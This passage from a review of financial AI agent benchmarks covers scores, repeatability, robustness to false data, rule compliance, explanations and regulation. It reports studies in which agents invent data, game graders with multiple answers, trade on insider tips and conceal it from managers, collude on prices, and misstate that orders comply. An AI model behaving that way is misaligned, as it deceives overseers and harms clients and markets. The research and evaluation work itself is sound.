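| *DeepFinance* | 21 | Share of criteria met | 57.6% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

These percentages measure different things, so a higher one doesn't mean the work is easier or the agent is more useful. In *BankerToolBench*, GPT-5.4 met slightly more than half of the weighted criteria, but only 2% of its deliverables met every criterion the bankers considered critical. The bankers rated none of the AI work as ready to send.

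The *GDPval* result comes from Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with a rating of 1866. These ratings come from comparing models with each other, so they don't show how often Opus 5.5 would match a professional. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600, and under the usual formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it would win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

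Scores on the banking tasks in APEX-Agents have risen quickly. The best models completed 27.3% of the tasks in January 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 was in second place with 47.7%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71.3% in a harness called Loop, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. The change of harness may account for part of that rise. Only 27 of the 160 original banking tasks required a file, and many asked for a single figure. A high score is therefore limited evidence that an agent can prepare a whole presentation or financial model.

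### Errors behind a finished surface

In several of these benchmarks, some work that looked complete failed on closer inspection. In *Finch*, agents sometimes replaced a spreadsheet's formulas with fixed numbers. The cells looked the same on screen, and human graders sometimes missed changes that the LLM judge caught. In *FINCosmos*, by contrast, programs found errors that the LLM judge had missed. In both cases, the more successful check compared the files' contents instead of relying on how they looked.

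A financial model can be useless if it contains fixed numbers instead of formulas. One *BankerToolBench* task was to build a spreadsheet showing how buying the software company PagerDuty would affect Datadog's earnings. GPT-5.4 did the calculations in a separate program and pasted in the results, so a banker who changed the purchase price would see nothing else change. The spreadsheet scored 22 out of 100.

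Invented data is even harder to spot. On another task, GPT-5.4 noted that it needed a reliable source on the drug eblasakimab to avoid relying on memory. It searched for the developer's filings, found none, and put specific clinical trial results into the presentation anyway. A reader would have to look for the source of each figure to discover this.

In *DeepFinance*, agents often did a calculation correctly with the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they used an incorrect earnings figure to calculate how much a company could borrow. Agents also found important facts without using them. In one acquisition, changing the closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. In several attempts, leading models noted the buyer's right to choose the date but never found the saving.

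An agent can also hide uncertainty by giving several answers. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models were doing this on tasks with one correct answer. The old grader gave credit if the right answer appeared anywhere, although a banker normally has to choose one figure for a financial model. The new grader gives such answers no credit, which lowered the main score of some older models by more than 20%.

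The revised tasks also test whether agents look for instructions that the request leaves out. The missing preferences are in emails, spreadsheets and other files, and the prompt tells agents they can find them there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Kimi K3's pass rate was 29.7% higher when it searched, the largest increase of any model. Searching files is a different skill from questioning a client, who may not have written the answer down anywhere. *DeepFinance* doesn't test how agents question a client, because Hahn and colleagues turned off the tool for asking the user.

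### What professionals would score

*GDPval* is the only one of the five whose score directly compares agents with professionals. Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% doesn't quite mean the model is as good as the professionals. If experts called 20% of comparisons a tie, an equally good model would score 60%. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The public set has five tasks per occupation, too few for a reliable score for financial analysts alone.

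Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert judged GPT-5's version better than the professional's.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once and redoing any unsatisfactory work. A task took a professional an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing the model's version took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4 minutes, and its work was good enough 39% of the time:

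4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves about 11%. The estimate assumes that the reviewer recognizes all the work that needs redoing. If the reviewer misses a silent failure, the estimate counts it as time saved, although someone may have to redo the work later or bear a loss.

In the other four benchmarks, professionals' work mainly serves as a reference for grading. Experts did 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, but Vidgen and colleagues report how long they took (1.37 hours on average) rather than how many tasks they passed. For *BankerToolBench*, bankers reviewed each other's work while developing the criteria, and they pointed out different flaws in the same documents. Some human drafts would therefore probably not count as ready to send either, so "0% ready to send" is hard to interpret without the figure for junior bankers.

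*FINCosmos* has no human score either. Researchers could give analysts the same vague requests, simulated client and data tools, once with the agents' time limit and once with a full day. If experienced analysts also left out the trade log, the benchmark's instructions should explicitly require it before its absence counts as a failure. If they supplied it and their returns matched, the agents' results would be much stronger evidence that agents fall short of professional ability.

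## Repeatability and resistance to bad data

A bank that uses an agent to screen payments for money laundering needs consistent decisions as well as a good average score. If a regulator asks about a payment, the bank may have to run the case again and should get the same answer. A misspelled name or a wrong figure in the file also shouldn't lead to a completely different action.

Accuracy is how often an agent's decisions are right, repeatability is how often it makes the same decision on the same input, and robustness is how little its decisions change when the input is altered slightly or falsified. An agent can have any one of these without the others. For example, an agent might have to escalate or dismiss each payment. If it escalates every odd dollar amount, it is perfectly repeatable but no more accurate than guessing, and changing $10,000 to $10,001 reverses its decision. If it flips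 a coin, it is robust because false data can't influence it, but it is neither accurate nor repeatable. An accurate agent might be right 90% of the time but get different payments wrong on each run, and it might dismiss any payment with a false note saying that a colleague has already cleared it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds two properties: whether a system can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. It argues that a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable, so researchers have to measure reliability separately.

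### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds in all of k runs is:

P(all k runs succeed) = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 1% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. It would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of 20 successes in a row.

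Researchers call this measure pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 99% for three runs of the same agent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a bank that acts on the first answer doesn't benefit from a later success.

An average score doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents both average 80%. One has an 80% chance of succeeding at every task, while the other always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Over 20 runs of each task, the first agent gets about 1% of the tasks right every time, and the second gets 80%. A firm could use the second agent safely if it knew which tasks the agent fails and kept those away from it. Most real agents fall between the two, so researchers have to rerun each task instead of calculating repeatability from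 a benchmark's average.

Runs are not independent when they share a cause of error. A model may misread the same table the same way every time, and one wrong price can spoil every decision made that day. If three independent runs each had an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If the runs always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 80% of the time, and the runs would agree even when they were wrong.

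### Rerunning the same financial cases

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tests whether agents repeat their decisions. The March version reported more than 4,700 runs of seven models on three tasks: screening payment alerts, checking trades against portfolio limits, and handling errors in financial data. It concluded that small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. Leading models gave the same decision in every run on 50% to 96% of cases, and their accuracy varied.

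The results tables support only part of this conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B was unanimous on 94% to 100% of cases, but GPT-OSS-20B, also in the small group, was unanimous on only 62% to 86%. Qwen's repeatability came partly from giving most cases the same answer. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the payment alerts, although that was the right answer for only 20%. An agent that always answered "dismiss" would have been perfectly repeatable and 50% accurate, which is better than four of the six models that used tools.

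Models running on the researcher's own machines generally had eight runs per case, while those reached through a company's service had three. A model that gives its usual answer nine times out of ten will give the same answer every time on about 73% of cases with three runs, but only 43% with eight. The comparison therefore favoured the leading models, which makes Qwen's result more striking.

A later version of the paper covers only 2,957 runs. It drops the accuracy findings and the portfolio task, which had inconsistent totals and labels. Ren and colleagues still cite the earlier figures in their November survey. The models are also old. The run records include Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, both from May 2025, although the March version called Opus 4 "Opus 4.5".

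More recently, in July, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two models three times on each of 100 payment and data-error cases. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for a case.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, their inputs and their results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

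This measure is more lenient than requiring every run to agree. With three runs per case, these figures mean all three decisions matched on at least 85% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and at least 83% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the earlier paper, the averages for the same two tasks were 83% for Claude Sonnet 4, 81% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 68% for Claude Opus 4. The newer models are therefore not clearly more repeatable than the best of the older ones. The comparison is rough because the settings changed and because the older software had a flaw that could make it record a default decision when it failed to read the model's answer.

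An agent can also reach the same decision from different evidence, so a repeated answer doesn't prove that the agent repeated its analysis. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated the problem to a person. In two runs, it found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. In the other, it worded its search slightly differently and found nothing. Khatchadourian doesn't treat such differences as errors, since several routes to a decision can be reasonable.

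### False news and false account records

Ren and colleagues review two studies of manipulated news. In one, altering headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. In the other, 69% of the invented news items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% of all the items changed its trade.

An agent can also have false information about its own account. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of false information on two agents in a one-month backtest covering about 100 companies from the NASDAQ-100 index. Each agent started with $5,000. One chose its own tools and actions, while the other followed fixed steps.

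| False information | Flexible agent's return | Flexible agent's largest holding, as a share of its portfolio | Fixed-step agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 39% | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| News | 5.3% | 77% | 5.8% |
| Instructions | 0.9% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Past trades | 1.9% | 43% | −0.2% |
| Current holdings | 9.8% | 63% | −61.0% |

The last row shows why return alone can't measure robustness. The flexible agent's records wrongly showed no holding in one stock, so it kept buying more of it. It earned more than it did with correct records, but only because the stock's price rose, and its portfolio became much less diversified. The fixed-step agent's records always showed shares left to sell, so it kept selling and built up a huge bet on falling prices. Its maximum drawdown was 92%.

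An investor with a real account would probably have lost less, because the agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times its capital and a broker would normally have limited them much earlier. The result still shows that an agent can follow its procedure correctly and take enormous risks if its records are wrong. Checking the agent's record of its holdings against the broker's before each trade would have caught the error.

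The smaller effects are less certain because Yan and colleagues report only one result for each condition, and trading returns can differ by several percentage points between repeated runs. They describe the fixed-step agent's 5.8% return with false news as close to its normal result, but its runs on uncorrupted data in the other tests earned only about 1%. For the flexible agent, the fairest comparison is its run with real news, which returned 11.6% with a largest holding of 80%. False news cut that return by more than half, but the agent was already making concentrated bets when the news was accurate.

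### Manipulated prices and copied ratings

In *TraderBench*, the cryptocurrency test described earlier, a model's score could stay the same under manipulated prices either because the model was robust to them or because it hardly traded. The second reason probably explains why the seven models with nearly identical scores did about equally well on clean data and on all three altered versions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 seem to have traded actively, and their scores of about 47 varied by less than 2.5 points between versions. Their results are better evidence of robustness, although Yuan and colleagues ran each model only once.

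The largest failure, Gemma3-27B's steep fall on noisy prices, doesn't show in the average score. The model still had the best cryptocurrency average, partly because its high score on clean data counted for 40% of it.

Agents also have to decide how much to trust other people's opinions. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) used 8,868 reports in which an analyst rated a company's shares bullish, neutral or bearish. They showed models the original report, a version without the analyst's rating, or a version with a false rating, then asked them to rate the shares themselves.

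GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when it couldn't see the rating and 94.6% when it could. It repeated false ratings 33.5% of the time. Without a rating, it disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time, so it would have chosen the false rating on its own at most that often. Showing it false ratings therefore made those answers more frequent by at least 20.9 percentage points.

The effect ranged from 11.5% for Gemma 7B to 60.4% for Mistral 7B. Only three of the 19 models copied the false rating more than half the time, so Ren and colleagues overstate the result when they write that models "largely copy" whatever rating they see. Many of the models tested were small and old, but GPT-5's result shows that the problem isn't limited to them.

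Accuracy was a poor way to detect this copying, because GPT-5's ratings matched the shares' later performance about as often with the analyst's real rating (33.0%) as without it (33.6%). Hu and Zhao classified 40% of the shares as neutral performers, so always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate than GPT-5 in either case, and more accurate than the analysts, who were right 33.1% of the time.

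*Sell Me This Stock* reports a similar problem in financial advice. It replayed 23-turn conversations with eight models, using clean and manipulated market data. With manipulated data, 65% to 99% of turns contained recommendations unsuited to the client's risk tolerance, but the usual quality scores barely changed. Those scores measured whether a share was relevant to the conversation, and a risky share can be as relevant as a safe one.

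### Ordinary faults that few tests include

Most of these studies involve deliberate manipulation. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers rarely study ordinary failures, such as outages or a vendor changing its model. The March version of *Replayable Financial Agents* proposed feeding agents missing values and six-month-old data, but the test with old data was never run, and some of the other stress-test results were projections from a ten-case pilot.

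Suppose a client wants to sell a share if its price falls 5% from $100. The price feed freezes at $100 while the market price drops to $92. The agent will keep the share in every repeat of the test, and its decision will match the data it received. To catch the error, the agent has to check the time of the last price.

Missing data can be just as misleading. If a company's debt is missing from a database and the agent treats the blank as zero, a heavily indebted company will look safe. During an outage, an agent might send an order, receive no confirmation and send it again, buying twice as many shares as intended. In both cases, the agent should stop and check before acting, but a test that gives credit only for completing the task would penalize it for doing so.

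Vendor updates are hard to test because a hosted model can change without the user changing anything. A firm can regularly rerun a fixed set of old cases, but it first needs to know how much the answers vary without an update. Suppose 6 of 100 decisions normally differ from the originals. If each case varies independently, chance will often move that number up or down by two or three. Nine changed decisions would be weak evidence of an update, while 15 would be a good reason to investigate.

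### Whether risk should come before average return

*Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should judge financial agents first on their risks, then on accuracy or return. It recommends publishing stress scenarios alongside test data and making a "safety budget" a main criterion for success. An earlier version, *Position: Standard Benchmarks Fail* (2025), proposes ten measures of risk, including how errors spread through later steps and what happens when outside tools fail.

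The strongest reason for this approach is that failures in finance can cost far more than successes earn. *FinVault* (2026) says task-completion rates don't reflect this. Suppose one agent gains 1% in each of 99 months and loses 60% in one other month, while another gains 0.3% every month. The first has the higher average monthly return, 0.39% against 0.30%. But after 100 months, an investor who reinvests all gains would be up 7% with the first agent and 35% with the second. If the bad month is equally likely to be any of the 100, a one-year test has an 88% chance of missing it.

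The argument also applies outside trading. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) points out that choosing the wrong tool, exceeding a permission or failing to refer a case to a person can matter more than the quality of the final answer. For example, an agent that sometimes makes unauthorized payments would be a poor choice for a bank, even if it writes excellent reports.

However, a ranking based only on risk would reward agents for doing nothing. An agent that holds only cash has no drawdown, and one that escalates every payment never misses a criminal but leaves all the work to the bank's staff. A better approach is to set minimum standards for risk and compare return or accuracy only among agents that meet them. Testers should also publish the result for each type of fault, since an average could hide a disastrous response to one type. *From Tasks to Teams*, which extends risk testing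 to groups of agents, reports several risk scores instead of a single total.

A benchmark score can depend on which language model grades the answers. When Yuan and colleagues had three models grade the same answers from GPT-5.2, its score for retrieving financial information ranged from 49.4 to 78.2. Its cryptocurrency score, which came from trading results, varied by only 0.3 points. Testers should therefore calculate drawdowns, position sizes and broken limits directly wherever they can, rather than have a language model grade them.

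Stress tests can easily miss rare failures. If an agent passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. For dangers that a firm can define in advance, such as holding too much of one share, it is usually easier to have separate software check each order against the broker's records and block any that would exceed the firm's limit than to rely on tests.

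## Conduct, explanations and records

Suppose an agent buys a share at $50 and sells it a week later at $60. A trading benchmark records a gain of 20%. But the agent may have acted on a tip from a company insider, which is illegal, or the client may have allowed it to buy only bonds. Its report may give a reason that had nothing to do with the purchase, or the firm may have kept too little information for anyone to check what happened. Any of these problems could make an accurate and profitable agent unacceptable.

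### Trading on an insider tip

In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 used the tip more than half the time and usually hid this when it reported to its manager. When given the firmest instruction against illegal trading, GPT-4 still made such trades, but very rarely.

GPT-4 is now obsolete, but Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in *When Agents Collude* with seven open models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The agent manages a portfolio and learns privately of an upcoming merger, while the public recommendation is to hold the share. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger. No prompt tells it to use or hide the tip.

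The researchers varied the agent's instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the kind of pressure it faced, such as a threat to the firm's survival. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one gathers information, one recommends a strategy, and one decides and reports the decision.

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason, if it traded on the tip | 90.8% | 91.4% |
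| Kept hiding it under questioning, if it hid it at first | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams and single agents that traded on the tip hid the reason about equally often. Nearly all of the difference in the last row comes from teams trading on the tip almost twice as often as single agents did. The division of work may explain part of this, because the first team member's role was to pass on relevant public and private information. That may have made the tip look like ordinary research to the other two. Giving a single agent the same instruction would show how much of the effect comes from teamwork.

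When the firm's survival was at stake, 95.6% of teams traded on the tip, compared with 41.5% of single agents. Even when given ethical instructions, 80% of teams under this pressure traded on the tip and kept hiding it when questioned. An instruction that works for one model in one situation may therefore fail in another.

Training helped more. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and then had each model learn from an honesty-trained model of the same size or smaller. The share of teams that did all three fell from 62% to 30% after the first step and to 15% after the second, but it was still 28% when the firm's survival was at stake.

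None of these models was among the leading ones of late 2026. A newer model's refusal to trade would also be hard to interpret, because the scenario has been public since 2023 and the model may recognize it.

### Orders that break the rules

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary rules. In September, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi K3 traded a simulated share in sessions of 30 decisions each. The rules varied by session and included limits on daily price changes, short selling and same-day resale of shares. Software blocked any order that broke a rule and recorded the attempt.

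| Model | Orders that broke a rule | Sessions without any orders | Orders that broke a rule, excluding those sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | 14.3% |

The first column is an average over sessions, and a session without orders counts as 0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is lower because it never tried to trade in many sessions. The last column, calculated from the other two, excludes those sessions, and the three models' figures there are similar. Kimi K3's figures are less certain because it completed only 77% of its sessions.

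A model can also state a rule correctly and still break it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro was shown a price of $118.10 in a market where prices could move by at most 10% a day. The previous close was $102.30, so the upper limit was $112.53. The model wrote that the 15.4% rise was far above the limit, then tried to sell 900 shares and claimed that its order complied with all the rules. The situation was artificial, because a real exchange with this limit wouldn't have allowed trades at $118.10, but the model's explanation still contradicts its order.

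Ren and colleagues describe a test of whether agents exceed their authority. Attackers tried to get 36 unauthorized actions approved. An agent without special controls accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked each proposed trade against the client's mandate and the required approvals, it blocked all 36 and still passed all eight legitimate requests. The test was small, but its results are a good reason to keep permission checks outside the model.

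Other safety tests, such as *FinSafetyBench* (2026), score a model's answers to fixed prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's order shows that a model can answer a question about a rule correctly and still place an order that breaks it, so these tests aren't enough.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Researchers can check a model's explanation by changing the model's inputs and seeing how its answer changes. If a model estimates a company's chance of bankruptcy at 4% with its actual debt and at 3% with a typical level of debt, the company's debt added about one percentage point to the estimate. SHAP, a standard method, averages such effects over many combinations of the other inputs.

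*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP to estimate how each input affected the predictions of four small open models. The models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of finance workers' licences. When asked whether each input had a positive, neutral or negative impact, the models gave answers that agreed with SHAP between 25% and 57% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% for guessing.

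This is weaker evidence of misleading explanations than it appears. The researchers asked the models about each input in general, not about particular decisions. The word "positive" was also ambiguous. The prompt named bankruptcy as the "positive" outcome, but a model could still have called high profits "positive" because they are good for a company, even though they make bankruptcy less likely. When the researchers also asked for reasons, agreement averaged 52% for loan repayment, where the two meanings coincide, and 36% for bankruptcy. The comparison covered only the loan task's 12 numerical inputs, so the difference is at most a hint that the wording mattered.

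In Alpha Arena, the real-money contest described earlier, models gave a written justification and a confidence score with every order. Ren and colleagues report that the models' confidence didn't track their performance. They also report that in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning, though one case doesn't show how common such differences are.

The insider-trading tests are better evidence because the researchers planted the tip and could see whether the model used it. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B privately noted that it had acted on insider information, then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted a promising market trend.

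An explanation can also mislead the reviewer. Luo and colleagues asked four models to review 256 recorded orders, half of which the trading software had blocked. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 blocked orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, but only 2 when the prompt told it to check the order against the rules. The other three models showed no clear effect. A firm that uses a model to review orders could have it judge each order before showing it the explanation.

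### Herding and keeping prices high

Some harmful behaviour shows up only when there are many agents. They might all sell at once in a crisis, or keep prices above the level that competition would produce. The evidence of this comes almost entirely from simulations.

Ren and colleagues review several studies of pricing. GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms quickly settled above the competitive level, and small changes to their prompts moved prices up or down. In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably reveal this kind of behaviour. In another study, the model whose reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. These agents were mostly sellers setting prices or dividing up markets, so the results may not apply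 to agents that invest.

The evidence on herding is mixed. Agents with similar prompts made correlated trades in one simulated market, but in Federal Reserve experiments, agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Both results could hold in real markets, because agents that ignore each other will still trade alike if they use the same model and read the same news. Live arenas publish trades that could help settle the question, but none of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed applies a standard measure of herding to those trades.

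### Rebuilding one trade

To find out why an agent placed an order, a reviewer needs records that don't depend on the agent's own account. Ren and colleagues list five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention.

They illustrate this with an invented trade in Nvidia shares. On Day 1 an agent receives an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9 a loss leads to a review. The table compares the records for the Day 5 order with what Nof1 published about a real bitcoin order by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Alpha Arena.

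| Element | Invented Nvidia order | Real bitcoin order |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, its source and its arrival time | Prices and indicators at 10:10 on 19 October 2025 |
| Reasoning | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence | A reasoning trace and a justification, with 72% confidence |
| Link from order to intent | A stated intent to buy 1,000 shares, checked against a limit of 3,000 | A plan to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 to limit the loss |
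| Model version and configuration | The model, prompt and settings in use on Day 5 | The model's name and some settings, but not its full instructions |
| Human intervention | The desk head's approval | None, since the models traded without human involvement |

If the reviewer of the Nvidia order had only the agent's reasoning, she would find a sensible argument for buying. With the input record, she can search the original news feed for the headline and find that it isn't there. The limit check and the approval show that the agent had permission to trade. With the model version and settings, she can rerun the decision with and without the headline to see whether the headline changed the outcome.

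Even with these five elements, the reviewer cannot answer some questions. The broker filled only 800 of the 1,000 shares, so the firm owned 2,800 while the agent's records showed 3,000. The reviewer needs the broker's statement to discover the discrepancy. She also needs a history of the agent's memory to see that the incorrect share count led to the Day 3 purchase but did not affect a bond trade on Day 4.

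Ren and colleagues found no study that records all five elements. The closest, including Alpha Arena, record three. This finding is provisional, because one person classified the studies and often worked from summaries. The count also slightly understates Alpha Arena's record-keeping, since there were no human approvals to record. The missing instructions are a more serious gap, because Nof1 found that small changes to the prompt could strongly affect the models' behaviour. An outsider without the full prompt therefore can't properly rerun the bitcoin decision.

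A firm that reviews only losing trades would miss many problems. Ren and colleagues cite a study of attacks on teams of trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. The firm should therefore also review a random sample of orders.

### What supervisors expect

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sent to banks in April with letter SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks and issued the guidance with the Federal Reserve, explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for not following it.

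The law firm Davis Polk notes that the agencies promised to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that general risk-management expectations still apply in the meantime, as do the other rules on what banks do with AI's output.

Ren and colleagues summarize several other supervisors' expectations:

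- FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond a user's authority or intent. It expects testing, monitoring and human oversight.
- ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from others. Its February 2026 briefing extends expectations on governance and explainability to AI.
- The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its model-risk principles to all models that inform business decisions, including AI. Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, will explicitly cover AI in its own rules from May 2027. Both expect closer review of riskier models.
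- The SEC requires brokers to store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them, or to keep a trail from which the originals can be restored. The rule covers the firm's books, and it is unclear whether an agent's prompts and memory count as part of them.

The Bank of England is also using simulations to study whether AI agents could herd in a crisis. The table shows how far existing tests cover these expectations.

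| Expectation | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stay within their authority (FINRA) | Blocked orders in *ReguSim* | Most real rules and all real clients |
| People oversee agents (FINRA) | The test with 36 unauthorized actions, which records approvals | Whether the person approving would notice a bad order |
| Firms can explain decisions (ESMA) | The insider-trading tests | The leading models of late 2026 |
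| Riskier models get closer review (PRA, OSFI) | None | Everything |
| Records survive unaltered (SEC) | The trade-log check in *FINCosmos* | Whether someone changed the log |
| Agents don't herd in a crisis (Bank of England) | Simulated markets | Agents from different firms in a live market |

Supervisors haven't prescribed a format for agents' records or explained how an examiner should test an agent's account of its decisions. Ren and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help with both. Researchers would plant a known error, such as a false headline, let the agent trade, and then give a reviewer only the records. The score would be the share of affected orders the reviewer finds and the number of unaffected orders she flags.
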